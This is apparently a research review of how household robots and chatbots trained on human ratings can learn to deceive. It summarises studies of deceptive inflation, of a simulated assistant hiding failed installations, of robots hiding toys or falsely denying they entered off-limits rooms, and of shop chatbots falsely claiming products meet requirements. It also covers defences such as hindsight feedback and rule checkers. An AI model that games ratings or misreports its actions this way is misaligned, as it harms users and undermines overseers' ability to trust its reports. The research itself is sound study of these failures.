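Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, both by comparing the trained policy with the truly best one. *Deceptive inflation* means the trained policy has a larger average overestimation error and looks better to the person. *Overjustification* means it has a smaller average underestimation error but is truly worse, because it gives up too much to make its good work visible. Their example is a PhD student who meets with an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, so the adviser is better informed but they have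 no time to plan the next steps.

Under either definition, a policy counts as deceptive if training has pushed it towards behaviour that earns reward by giving people false beliefs, whether or not the robot intends anything.

The main theorem says that if the best-looking policy is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not the best-looking, then the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from simple arithmetic. For any policy,

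average apparent value = average true value + average E⁺ − average E⁻

The policy that RLHF prefers has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value. People must therefore either overestimate its value more than they do the best policy's, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is called overjustification.

The theorem assumes that a given situation always looks the same to the person, that training has unlimited comparisons, and that people choose by applying the formula above to what they believe. It doesn't specify how large the errors will be, and an error of any size counts. Lang and colleagues also assume that the person doesn't know the robot's policy. Someone who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how often the robot hides things would rate it correctly on average, even without looking.

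Lang and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated assistant that installs software. The assistant can suppress error messages, and the person sees only the log. If the person is not suspicious enough of an empty log, the assistant learns to hide failed installations. In a second task, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the person is too suspicious of an empty log, the assistant learns to produce long logs that people don't want to read. The point where the assistant's behaviour changed matched the theory exactly in the first task and nearly always in the second.

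### Toys under the sofa

The same can happen in a living room. Suppose a robot has to clear toys off the floor before the owner comes home. Putting them in the cupboard is worth 10 to the household, but the robot has time to finish on 60% of evenings. On the others, the toys are still on the floor, which is worth 0. The robot can always push them under the sofa in time, but that is worth −2 because someone has to get them out later.

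The owner rates the robot after looking at the floor. If the floor is clear, the owner thinks there is some chance p that the toys are under the sofa, so values a clear floor at 10 × (1 − p) − 2 × p, or 10 − 12p. A trusting owner with p = 0.1 values it at 8.8.

The robot can also put the toys away and leave the cupboard doors open so the owner can see the toys. This takes no extra time, but people walk into the doors, which reduces the value of a finished job from 10 to 7. The table shows the average value of each option.

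| What the robot does | True value | Apparent value, trusting owner (p = 0.1) | Apparent value, suspicious owner (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the toys away | 6.0 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| Pushes them under the sofa | −2.0 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| Puts them away and leaves the doors open | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Leaves them on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training favours the sofa (deceptive inflation) when the owner is trusting and the open doors (overjustification) when the owner is suspicious. The change comes when p is just under one half. Simply putting the toys away is best for the household, but it is not the best-rated option at any value of p.

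Hiding the toys looks better than putting them away because it clears the floor every time. If the robot could put them away on 99% of evenings, hiding them would earn only 0.09 points more from the trusting owner. So the incentive to hide a failure is strongest for chores that the robot does badly. It doesn't disappear as the robot improves, though, because a small bonus for speed would also favour hiding the toys.

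These numbers are invented, and a real owner's suspicion would change over time. An owner who once found toys under the sofa would rate the next clear floor differently. This would affect a maker less if it trained one policy on ratings from thousands of homes, because in any week most of the owners would not have looked under the sofa yet.

### What a maker can work out from the ratings

A maker that knows its raters can't see everything might try to correct for it. Suppose it knows that the owner suspects one clear floor in ten. The owner's rating of 8.8 then means that

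0.9 × (value of toys put away) + 0.1 × (value of toys under the sofa) = 8.8

The true values, 10 and −2, fit this equation. But so does a value of 8.8 for both, which would mean that the owner doesn't mind where the toys are, and a robot that assumed this would push them under the sofa. More ratings of clear floors can't show which values are right, because they all give the same equation. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*, and show that in some cases it allows a policy to be arbitrarily bad while fitting all the feedback. In other cases there is no ambiguity, and the feedback is enough to work out what the person wants.

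Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that was given the person's beliefs, in four variations of the software tasks. The standard version never found the best policy. The informed version found it in three of the four, though they attributed one of those successes to luck because the feedback in that case was still ambiguous.

This would be hard to do for a real household, because the maker would need to know what each owner believes on seeing a clear floor, and that varies from person to person. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, so a rough model of the owner could still help. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining partial feedback, which is easy to collect, with some feedback from people who see everything, which is harder to get. A few ratings from owners who had looked under the sofa would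 directly establish the value of −2.

### An untested scenario for home robots

The Failure-First project writes test scenarios for AI systems with physical bodies. Its *Reward Hacking in Embodied AI* presents ten, in settings from warehouses to surgery. In three of them, a robot works out how people evaluate it and then improves its ratings instead of its results. A home robot might do this by learning which surfaces its owner looks at and cleaning only those. One of the three scenarios is about a home-assistance robot, and Failure-First lists its harms as poorer hygiene and reduced trust.

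In every scenario, the robot receives a task, an explicit reward and safety instructions. It finds a gap between the reward and the purpose of the task, announces that it will exploit the gap, and cites its score in defence when a person objects. Failure-First has the robot announce its plan so that graders can recognise the behaviour, but acknowledges that a deployed system would probably not do so.

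These scenarios are imagined, so they don't show how often robots behave this way. When Failure-First later compared six families of tests, the reward-hacking family had grown to 20 scenarios, but none had been run, and the project doesn't appear to have published any runs since. Failure-First still ranked reward hacking as the second most severe of the six, based on what it describes as expert judgement.

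Failure-First plans to give the scenarios to language models as text and grade whether the model exploits the reward, exploits it partly or refuses. This would measure what a finished model writes when someone shows it a loophole, but not whether months of training on star ratings lead a robot to find the loophole by itself.

### Robots that misreport what they did

A robot can also mislead its owner by what it says. Lang and colleagues leave this out of their analysis by assuming that what people observe depends only on the state of the world, not on what the system tells them. They mention that an AI system managing someone's savings could falsely assure that person that the savings are growing.

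*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from this month, found false accounts of this kind in a simulated robot. It tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios, each presented both as a written hypothetical and as a simulation in which the model controlled the robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but when they controlled the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

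The knife is a serious failure, but if the model misunderstood the scene, it is incompetence, whereas the office denials are misreporting. The denials matter for home robots because some owners will declare rooms off limits and may have only the robot's report to tell them whether it stayed out. The 62% figure combines runs in which the model knew it had entered with runs in which it only suspected so, and a confident denial is worse when the model knew. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the figure is not an estimate of how often a robot would lie in a home.

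The denials don't show reward hacking, because the study tested finished models and did not train them on a score that a denial would raise. Earlier training on human approval may have taught Fable 5.1 to give reassuring answers, but the denials could have other causes. Researchers would need to test versions of a model with more and less training on people's ratings in the same office, to see whether more of this training makes denials more common.

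Training a robot on its owner's ratings would plausibly teach it to hide its failures. The owner may take off a star if the robot admits it went into the office by mistake, but has no reason to if they believe its denial. Replacing the owner with an AI judge would not necessarily help, since *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) gives an example in which one false success message in the log reversed a model's correct verdict that a robot was failing.

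### Asking for ratings after the consequences are known

One remedy is to ask people for their rating after they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of Robometer, tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that give advice. They argue that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict its consequences, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. It can then earn a better rating by making the person too optimistic. If people rate the advice after seeing its consequences, making them too optimistic doesn't improve the rating.

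Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people suffer them can be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A language model predicts what the user will do and what will follow, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving feedback. The simulation can contain errors, but the chatbot can't gain by distorting its answer, because the answer doesn't affect the simulator's model of the world.

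In the main experiment, the chatbot worked in an online shop. A customer needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or nothing. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when $400 would have bought a suitable one got 0.8.

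A larger language model simulated the customers during training. It compared pairs of conversations and chose the one with better service, either immediately or after receiving the outcome of the purchase. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice.

With immediate feedback, the customers' satisfaction rose throughout training while their true utility fell, ending below zero. One chatbot said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The result passes the test for gaming, because the harm grew with optimisation and the researchers measured it separately from the score. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the chatbot admitted that no television met the requirement. Results were similar for chatbots that recommended restaurants and university courses.

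Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, assigning half to each. Participants chatted, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and the buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used their choice to measure regret.

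| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a company that asked for stars at the end of each conversation would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Customers' first ratings correlated significantly with their true utility for the honest chatbot, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can fail to reflect a large difference in quality, at least when customers depend on the chatbot for the facts.

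Training on the shop alone also affected the model's honesty elsewhere. On a set of tests for made-up information, its average score was 0.44 before this training, 0.50 after training with hindsight, and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback. The changes are small, but they suggest that a habit of pleasing customers, or of telling them the truth, can carry over to other subjects.

### Would later ratings work in a home?

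Delaying the rating would make it less rewarding for the robot to hide toys under the sofa. Suppose the owner gives the rating the next day and has a probability d of having learned by then where the toys are. The average rating for pushing them under the sofa drops from 8.8 to 8.8 − 10.8d. The average for putting them away rises slightly, from 5.28 to 5.28 + 0.72d, because some owners will have seen the toys in the cupboard. Putting them away gets the better rating once d exceeds about 31%. Children ask for their toys often enough that a one-day delay might be sufficient.

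Contamination is a harder case because a family may never learn that the robot used one cloth on every surface, so d stays close to zero however long the maker waits. Even if someone falls ill, they are more likely to suspect a restaurant than the cloth. The shop experiment avoided this problem because each buyer was told whether the product had the required feature. A maker could do something similar in test homes by showing raters a swab result or the robot's contact history before asking for their opinion.

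Simulated consequences have a different weakness when the system being trained is a robot. A shop chatbot's answer can mislead the customer but doesn't change the television, whereas a robot's actions change the home, and the simulator has to predict the results. If the simulator doesn't model how a dirty cloth spreads bacteria, it will show raters the same healthy family whether the robot wipes with a clean cloth or a dirty one. The policy will then learn to save time by reusing the cloth, even though the robot has no way to cause the simulator's error.

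Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture consequences that develop over several stages, and call for simulations that adapt to the situation. Their training feedback came from a language model playing customers, and the people in their study learned about the outcome from a screen instead of experiencing it. They did not test a robot, and their longest chain of events was a conversation, a purchase and a possible return.

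## How do people lose trust in a household robot, and how is that measured?

Trust in a robot can be a belief or a behaviour. *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home* (Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2022) defines it roughly as the belief that the robot will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. As a behaviour, trust is reliance, such as leaving the robot alone with the dishes and not checking them afterwards. Belief and reliance don't always go together, since an owner with a bad back may rely on a robot she has little faith in, and another owner may hardly use a robot he thinks highly of.

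Lim, Robb and colleagues (2023) note in *Feeding the Coffee Habit* that people may misuse a robot they trust too much and stop using one they trust too little. The aim is *calibrated trust*, or relying on a robot as much as its reliability justifies. An owner might let a robot fold towels unsupervised but check the worktop after it has handled raw chicken.

Hidden failures make it very difficult for owners to calibrate their trust. Suppose that out of 100 evenings, a robot cleans the kitchen properly on 90, fails visibly on 2, and fails on the other 8 in ways that leave the kitchen looking clean. Suppose checking behind the appliances takes two minutes, and a failure nobody catches takes up half an hour later. Since 8 of the 98 clean-looking kitchens are not clean, a check would save about 2.4 minutes on average, more than the two minutes it takes. But an owner who judges by how the kitchen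 looks has no reason to check.

If the owner then moves the fridge and finds all eight failures at once, trust can fall too far. The owner no longer knows on which evenings the robot did the job properly, and may give up on it even though it does so nine times in ten. This loss of trust is a prediction, because trust experiments usually end within an afternoon and mostly use failures that people can see immediately.

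### How much trust a failure costs

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured trust with bets. They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that had to put a disposable water bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the bet and the confidence rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). The table shows how the score changed after the first video.

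| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Failed to grasp the bottle | −3.40 |
| Moved towards the bottle and froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug instead | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the trash instead | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash instead | +0.19 |
| Put the bottle in the trash | +1.31 |

About 30 people saw each video, and the evidence that the types of failure differed fell just short of the researchers' threshold. Violette and colleagues report that 42% of participants thought the robot in the thermos video had succeeded, although the bottle was still on the table. This was a wrong-object failure, like opening the wrong drawer, and it did not reduce trust in the robot. If a maker selected robots for the trust they inspire, it would tend to reject robots that grasp clumsily and keep robots that smoothly throw away the wrong container.

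Trust also came back quickly. After two more videos, both showing successes, 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Two successes are weak evidence, since a robot that fails one time in five will succeed twice in a row 64% of the time. People whose first video ended in failure remained somewhat more cautious, averaging 3.88, compared with 4.58 for those whose first video ended in success.

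Results with a physical robot also suggest that the first failure lowers trust the most. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people each solve six puzzles with a one-armed robot. They made the robot fail in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or closing its gripper too little to pick one up. Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 6.66 after the first puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure, then changed little over the next two failures.

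Trust fell somewhat further when the previous failure had been a harmless freeze than when it had been more serious, perhaps because people had come to expect only minor trouble. Some people also doubted themselves when the robot misplaced pieces. One participant said the mistake "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". An owner who can't find the colander might similarly blame their own memory before suspecting the robot.

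*The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (Bender, El Faramawy and colleagues, 2021) cites research by Desai and colleagues, who found that a drop in reliability damages trust more the earlier it comes. In the paper's own experiment, 15 people each carried a table with a robot. Trust averaged 4.16 among the eight who had no failures and 3.07 among the seven who had failures. The difference is large, but the failures happened when participants steered too close to an obstacle or stopped too soon, and people who were already uneasy with the robot may have been more likely to do this.

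People can also get used to a robot's mistakes. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), a study of robots that physically assist people, reports that ratings of a bathing robot's reliability and competence fell when it began to make errors, then returned almost to their starting level while the errors continued. Either the first drop was an overreaction or the later ratings were too generous. Researchers can't tell which from trust scores alone, because judging whether trust is well calibrated requires comparing it with the robot's actual error rate.

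### Warnings, explanations and apologies

A warning before a failure can prevent the loss of trust. Bender and colleagues cite a study in which people's trust ratings did not fall when the robot had warned them that its performance might drop. A warning also helps people calibrate their trust, because it tells them when to rely on the robot less. For example, a kitchen robot could say before it starts that it may not get the grease off a particular pan, and the owner would know to check that pan.

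An explanation at the time of the failure takes longer to work. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that refused a request for help halfway through. Half got the message "I'm busy", and the other half learned that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. Players repeatedly rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 during the game.

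| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. Webb and colleagues also gave players a 20-question trust questionnaire before and after the game. Scores fell from 70.6 to 64.2 without the explanation and from 72.2 to 66.4 with it. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size, so the questionnaire provides little evidence that the explanation helped.

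Apologies restore some trust even though they don't make the robot more reliable. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes a robot that apologised with a sad face after failing to deliver some material. Trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 after the failure, then rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. In a second task, the apology recovered 38%. According to research cited in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises all seem to restore less trust as failures accumulate.

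Promising to do better is a riskier way for a robot to respond to a failure. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe one study in which such a promise raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that promised and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded at all. If a maker measures trust only on the day of the failure, a robot that always promises to improve will look best.

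In the puzzle experiment, the robot sometimes ignored its failure, sometimes said that something might have gone wrong, and sometimes explained exactly what had happened and, where necessary, fixed it. For misplaced pieces and failed grasps, people trusted the robot much more when it admitted the failure than when it stayed silent, and the vague admission worked about as well as the precise one. Admitting to a freeze made no significant difference to trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues conclude that a robot may not need to mention every failure, since pointing out one that people barely noticed could reduce trust.

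That is reasonable advice for a 15-second pause. But a robot trained to keep its owner's trust could learn to apply it to every failure, admitting to a broken plate but not mentioning a contaminated cloth. Because its reports would be accurate whenever the owner could check them, the owner would be more likely to assume nothing was wrong when it reported nothing.

### A dishwasher robot and an open back door

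Research on household chores relies more on imagined robots. *A Taxonomy of Domestic Robot Failure Outcomes* (Cameron, Castle-Green and colleagues, 2024) describes four workshops with nine robotics experts and 16 members of the public. A University of Nottingham team that included a researcher from the appliance maker Beko ran them in 2023. Participants watched a robot arm stack plastic cups, then imagined having one at home to load and unload the dishwasher. They came up with 44 possible failures and scored each from 1 to 5 for probability and for impact. Multiplying the two scores gave a risk score of up to 25.

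Breaking dishes scored only 7.3 on average. A company that doesn't take responsibility for mistakes scored 22.5, and a robot that causes emotional harm scored 25, though only one workshop rated emotional harm. Participants rated a failure's impact higher when they were less sure how it might happen or what it would mean. A robot that does nothing when dishes come out dirty scored 10 on average, but the two expert workshops that rated this failure gave it 6 and 8, while a public workshop gave it 16. The experts may have underestimated how much a hygiene failure would bother an ordinary household.

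Cameron and colleagues used the discussions to classify what people might do after losing trust. People might stay away while the robot works, give it fewer tasks, use it less often or only under supervision, or stop using it. They might also leave bad reviews or refuse to buy from the company again. These scores and reactions come from people who had never lived with such a robot, so they are better evidence of what people worry about than of what they would do.

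A robot can also lose trust by solving a problem in a way its owner would never have chosen. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) asked 162 people online to judge stories about a robot that couldn't do exactly what someone had asked. In one version of each story, the robot did nothing. In the other three, it did something else instead, which the researchers call a repair, and gave an explanation that varied in detail between versions.

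People trusted the robot more when it attempted a repair. They called its behaviour appropriate in 24.6% of answers when it did nothing, 47.5% when it made a repair and named the type of conflict, 67.9% when it gave the reason for the conflict, and 76.5% when it also explained its choice. The repair was the same in the last three versions, so the explanation accounts for the 29-point rise from 47.5% to 76.5%. This effect is helpful if the explanation is true, but a convincing false explanation could make a bad decision look reasonable.

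Some repairs unsettled people even with an explanation:

- The owner asked the robot to walk the dogs. It couldn't, so it opened the back door to let them out. In 65% of answers, people called this inappropriate, and many worried about burglars and lost dogs.
- The owner asked it to clean the kitchen table, which someone else was using. It cleaned the counter instead, because it knew the owner's routine. This was inappropriate in 37% of answers, and one participant found it "confusing and creepy" that the robot had learned the routine.
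- The owner asked it to fill the dining room vase with flowers from the garden. It couldn't go outside, so it took the flowers from the living room vase. People objected in 51.9% of answers, since somebody would now have to refill the other vase.

In a follow-up, 24 people acted out similar stories with a physical robot. Of the eight who discussed safety risks, five wanted the robot not to attempt repairs by itself in such situations. People were more relaxed about privacy, provided they could limit the information the robot could have. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that stories are a weaker test than real experience, but their results suggest that a completed task can reduce trust more than an honest refusal, an effect that a score for filled vases would not measure.

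### Who stops using a robot, and why

Robots that do general housework are too new for studies lasting many months, so the evidence comes from simpler machines. Lim and colleagues put a talking robot barista in a university common room for six weeks and offered people a free drink every day. Of the 53 people who signed up, only 21 completed the final questionnaire. Fifteen of them said they would keep using the robot, five said they wouldn't, and one said probably not, unless the coffee remained free. Participants complained about repetitive conversation and slow service.

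Nobody knows why the other 32 did not finish. Some may have distrusted the robot, while others may have been bored, busy or tired of questionnaires. Regular use is hard to interpret too, because about a quarter of those who finished mentioned the free coffee as a motive. Trust correlated strongly with how useful people found the robot (r = 0.77), but this figure covers only those who finished.

Only some of the reasons people don't use a home robot have to do with trust, and daily life often interferes. Cagiltay, White and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factors that Shape Children's Long Term Engagement*, gave 14 families a reading robot for four weeks one summer and found that holidays, visitors and hobbies affected how much children used it. They also describe a six-month study by de Graaf and colleagues, who divided adults who didn't use their home robot into three groups. Resistors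 mentioned language problems and privacy. Rejectors were disenchanted with the robot or had trouble interacting with it. Discontinuers, who stopped after using it for some time, found it not adaptable or sociable enough.

A robot's novelty can also wear off while people still trust it. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) reports that families quickly did less of some activities, which had mainly helped children bond with the robot, but continued to value the core ones. Fading novelty should reduce the use of entertaining features first, without affecting useful chores. Lost trust should affect the chores connected with a failure, and owners should start to watch the robot or redo its work, which boredom gives them no reason to do. A maker that records only hours of use can't distinguish lost trust from fading novelty.

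Continued use doesn't prove benefit either. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) studied a social robot in the homes of autistic children. Of the 19 families that kept it throughout, 16 used it daily or nearly every day, and three used it on most days. But in an eight-week home study of such robots, *Beyond Usability* (2026) found that continued use reduced anxiety without consistently helping children socialise with people. Several children initiated more social contact after the robot was taken away.

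### What each measure misses

Researchers and makers can measure trust by asking people about it or by watching what they do.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire by Jian and colleagues | General trust in a machine, from 12 ratings | Whether the trust is justified |
| Questionnaire by Malle and Ullman | Separate aspects of trust, such as ability and motives | What people do when nobody asks |
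| Interventions | How often people stop or correct the robot | Failures that people don't see or tolerate |
| Re-checking | How often people inspect finished work | Why they check, and faults they can't see |
| Narrower tasks | Which chores people no longer hand over | Chores they never intended to hand over |
| Abandonment | Who stops using the robot | Everything that went wrong before then |

Two studies based on the same questionnaire may not have measured the same thing. Lee and colleagues used all 12 items of the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, whereas Bender and colleagues kept only four of the positively worded items because the negatively worded ones produced many outliers. Tabatabaei and colleagues used four items from Malle and Ullman, asking how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed. These questions suit a robot that drops puzzle pieces, but they would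 be less useful for one that hides its failures, since its owner might consider it both highly skilled and dishonest.

How often users intervene depends heavily on the situation, even though it seems a more objective measure. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) analysed 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. Trained observers counted 414 errors, but only 224 occasions when a user interrupted to correct the system. In two discussion tasks with nearly the same number of errors, 85 and 88, users made 82 corrections with the social robot and only 27 with the voice assistant. A maker that used corrections to estimate errors would have thought the voice assistant much more reliable. In a home, the number of corrections would also fall whenever the owner left the room.

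Moorman and colleagues proposed combining several measures in one experiment. Participants would watch a robot prepare a plate of banana and medicine in nine trials, with a success rate of 80%, and press a stop button if they expected it to fail or act unsafely. They would also complete both questionnaires and choose further tasks they would trust the robot to do. Because the researchers set the success rate, they could assess calibration by comparing people's trust with the robot's true reliability. The published proposal contains no results.

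How often owners re-check a robot's work is a closer measure of reliance, but re-checking also declines for reasons other than growing trust. *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (2026) studied long-term users of automated diabetes systems and found that people may check less over time even when their trust is well calibrated. An owner who stops looking behind the toaster after three months may do so because the robot has proved reliable or because they have got out of the habit.

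A robot's success rate can rise when its owners trust it with fewer chores. Suppose a robot succeeds in 98% of easy chores and 60% of hard ones, and one chore in five is hard. Its overall success rate is 90.4%. If owners lose trust in it and stop asking for the hard chores, the rate rises to 98% although the robot has not improved. To notice this, the maker has to track what people ask for as well as how often the robot succeeds.

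### How the average rating can rise while every home is less satisfied

Star ratings have a similar problem when unhappy customers leave. Suppose 100 homes rent a cleaning robot. Eighty are content and rate it 4.6, while the other 20 are unhappy and rate it 2.5. The mean is

0.8 × 4.6 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 4.18

Over the next few months, the 20 unhappy homes cancel. The other 80 also become less satisfied, and each now gives 4.4. The mean still rises from 4.18 to 4.4, because the cancellations raise it by 0.42, which outweighs the drop of 0.20 in the homes that stayed.

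The maker can avoid this mistake by following the same 100 homes throughout. If it keeps the last rating from each home that cancelled, the mean falls to 4.02. Even that may be too high, because people who cancel have probably become less satisfied since their last rating. The maker should also ask them why they cancelled, since a list of cancellations doesn't show whether the reason was boredom, cost or a case of food poisoning.

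The error matters more if the company uses current ratings to choose its software. A version that keeps all 100 homes at their original ratings scores 4.18, while one that drives away the 20 unhappy homes and disappoints the rest scores 4.4. The company would ship the second version, even if neither version had hidden a failure.

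## Which tests before deployment catch what success rates miss?

Before any household rates a robot, its maker can test for faults in chores that the robot finished. The maker can have a vision-language model criticise recordings, check whole executions against written rules, or measure how much the robot changed without being asked. These tests differ in what they can detect and how much work they take.

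### Asking a model to criticise the video

A person watching a robot can often spot faults that the success rate doesn't measure. In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give the examples of a robot that holds out scissors point first and one that opens a cabinet hard enough to damage the hinge. They collected 175 videos of 51 household tasks, most filmed with a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot's gripper. From these they built 114 test cases, each with a flawed video and a good one. In January 2024 they gave OpenAI's GPT-4V up to 30 frames from each video and asked it to list anything undesirable.

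GPT-4V found 69% of the problems people had marked, and 62% of its criticisms of the flawed videos were valid. But it criticised 94% of the good videos and 93% of the flawed ones, so the presence of criticism did not indicate whether a video was flawed.

Most of its errors were in perception. Of its 262 criticisms, 116 described something that did not happen in the video. When Guan and colleagues replaced the videos with written descriptions, GPT-4 correctly explained the bad step in 110 of 114 cases. This test was easier because the people who wrote the descriptions had already decided which details mattered.

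The researchers then simulated perfect perception by having people tell GPT-4V which of the events it mentioned had not occurred. Its precision rose to 98%, and it passed 98% of the good videos. But it now flagged only 78% of the flawed ones, because it tended to delete a criticism instead of correcting it. If 50 of 1,000 videos were flawed, this version would flag about 39 of them and about 17 good ones. That would be a useful filter, but someone would first have to check the events in nearly all 1,000 videos.

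GPT-4V is long out of date, so these percentages are a poor guide to current critics. Newer models can still have perception problems, as with the 2026 reward models that could not identify which drawer a robot had opened. A video critic needs only a recording and can detect a fault that nobody thought to list, but it is unlikely to detect a weakened hinge or a contaminated cloth, because both can look normal.

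### Checking rules at every step

If the developer knows what to look for, a program can check every moment of an execution. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robots. At each step, its program reads facts from the simulator, such as which objects are touching and whether the gripper is closed. It then checks the sequence of facts against rules written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time.

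One of the rules concerns raw food. Slightly simplified, it is

□(raw contact → ((¬clean contact U sanitised) ∨ □¬clean contact))

□ means "at every step from here on", ¬ means "not", U means "until" and ∨ means "or". So after touching raw food, the robot must not touch anything clean until it has been sanitised. Without the part after ∨, a robot that was never sanitised would break the rule even if it never touched anything clean again.

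Suppose a robot holds raw chicken from second 10 to second 13 and puts it in a pan. It picks up a clean bowl at second 40 and sets it on the table at second 43. A success check passes the robot because the chicken is in the pan and the bowl is on the table. The rule checker ignores any contact of a second or less, so it marks the robot as contaminated just after second 11 and records a violation just after second 41. If the robot had washed its gripper at second 25, the rule checker would not have recorded a violation.

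The kitchen simulator in *SafeManip* has no cleaning action, so "sanitised" is always false, and a robot can obey the contamination rule only by keeping away from clean objects. The tasks also place raw food against boards and plates. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the contamination results as a property of the benchmark, not as a measure of each robot's hygiene.

The rules are hard to write correctly. An obvious rule for carrying things is that once the robot grasps an object, the grasp must stay stable until release. But this rule fails a robot that is still holding the object properly when the recording ends, and it can pass one that lets the object slip, because the slip looks like a release. Huang and colleagues split the rule in two, and they expanded their ten readable templates into 20 working rules built from 52 basic facts. Each rule can still cover many objects, such as different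 kinds of meat, because a database records properties like "raw" and "fragile" for 262 types of object and fixture.

### Whether better robots follow the rules better

Huang and colleagues tested seven robot policies on up to 90 tasks, with 50 attempts at each. In a kitchen simulator, 29% to 42% of attempts broke at least one rule, depending on the policy, and some of those attempts still succeeded. On simpler tabletop tasks, the figure ranged from 3% to 27%.

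A robot that does more has more chances to break a rule, so the researchers divided the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied, such as at the start of a grasp. On the tabletop tasks, policies with higher success rates had far fewer violations per occasion (r = −0.99). In the kitchen, the more successful policies tended to have more (r = 0.66), but only five policies were tested there and the correlation was not statistically significant. The kitchen result therefore only weakly supports the researchers' statement that the most capable policies are often the least safe.

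A more convincing comparison used three versions of one policy that differed only in their training data. Their success rates ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, but violations per opportunity stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The total amount of violation fell by 26%, but the number of opportunities also fell, so a developer who looked only at the total would have seen a safety improvement that came from fewer opportunities.

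Although the average held steady across the three versions, unstable grasps fell from 0.044 to 0.025 per occasion, while failures to get food or liquid into the right container rose from 0.038 to 0.082. The policies learned from demonstrations and had no reward to exploit, so this isn't evidence of gaming, even though it resembles a pattern that would suggest it. More capable versions may have attempted harder transfers.

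Success was an especially poor guide to violations in the plating and serving tasks, where successful attempts had about 0.10 violations per occasion, compared with 0.06 for all attempts. In the kitchen, 12% of the shortest tasks involved a violation, compared with 60% of the longest, so tests of single actions may greatly understate the problems in a full evening's cleaning.

Huang and colleagues checked the program for false alarms by running it on recordings of people operating the robots by hand. It reported violations in 0.73% of its kitchen checks on these recordings, compared with 6.6% for the policies. A human reviewer agreed with all 81 violations it found in the recordings from both simulators. The reviewer looked at only 19 of the cases that passed, so the audit provides much less evidence about violations the program missed.

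The program also depends on information that a real robot doesn't have, including the exact position of every object and a complete list of contacts. A home robot would have to estimate these from cameras and touch sensors, and Huang and colleagues have not yet measured how much that would reduce accuracy.

### Chores that planners complete unsafely

The same idea works for the models that plan a robot's actions. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places 388 hazards in 161 simulated household tasks. Each hazard comes with a condition that the robot must meet before or after a particular step. In one task, the robot has to put an apple on a plate and finds a stain when it takes out the plate. If it wipes the plate only after putting the apple on it, the final scene looks fine, but the robot fails the test because the apple has already touched the stain.

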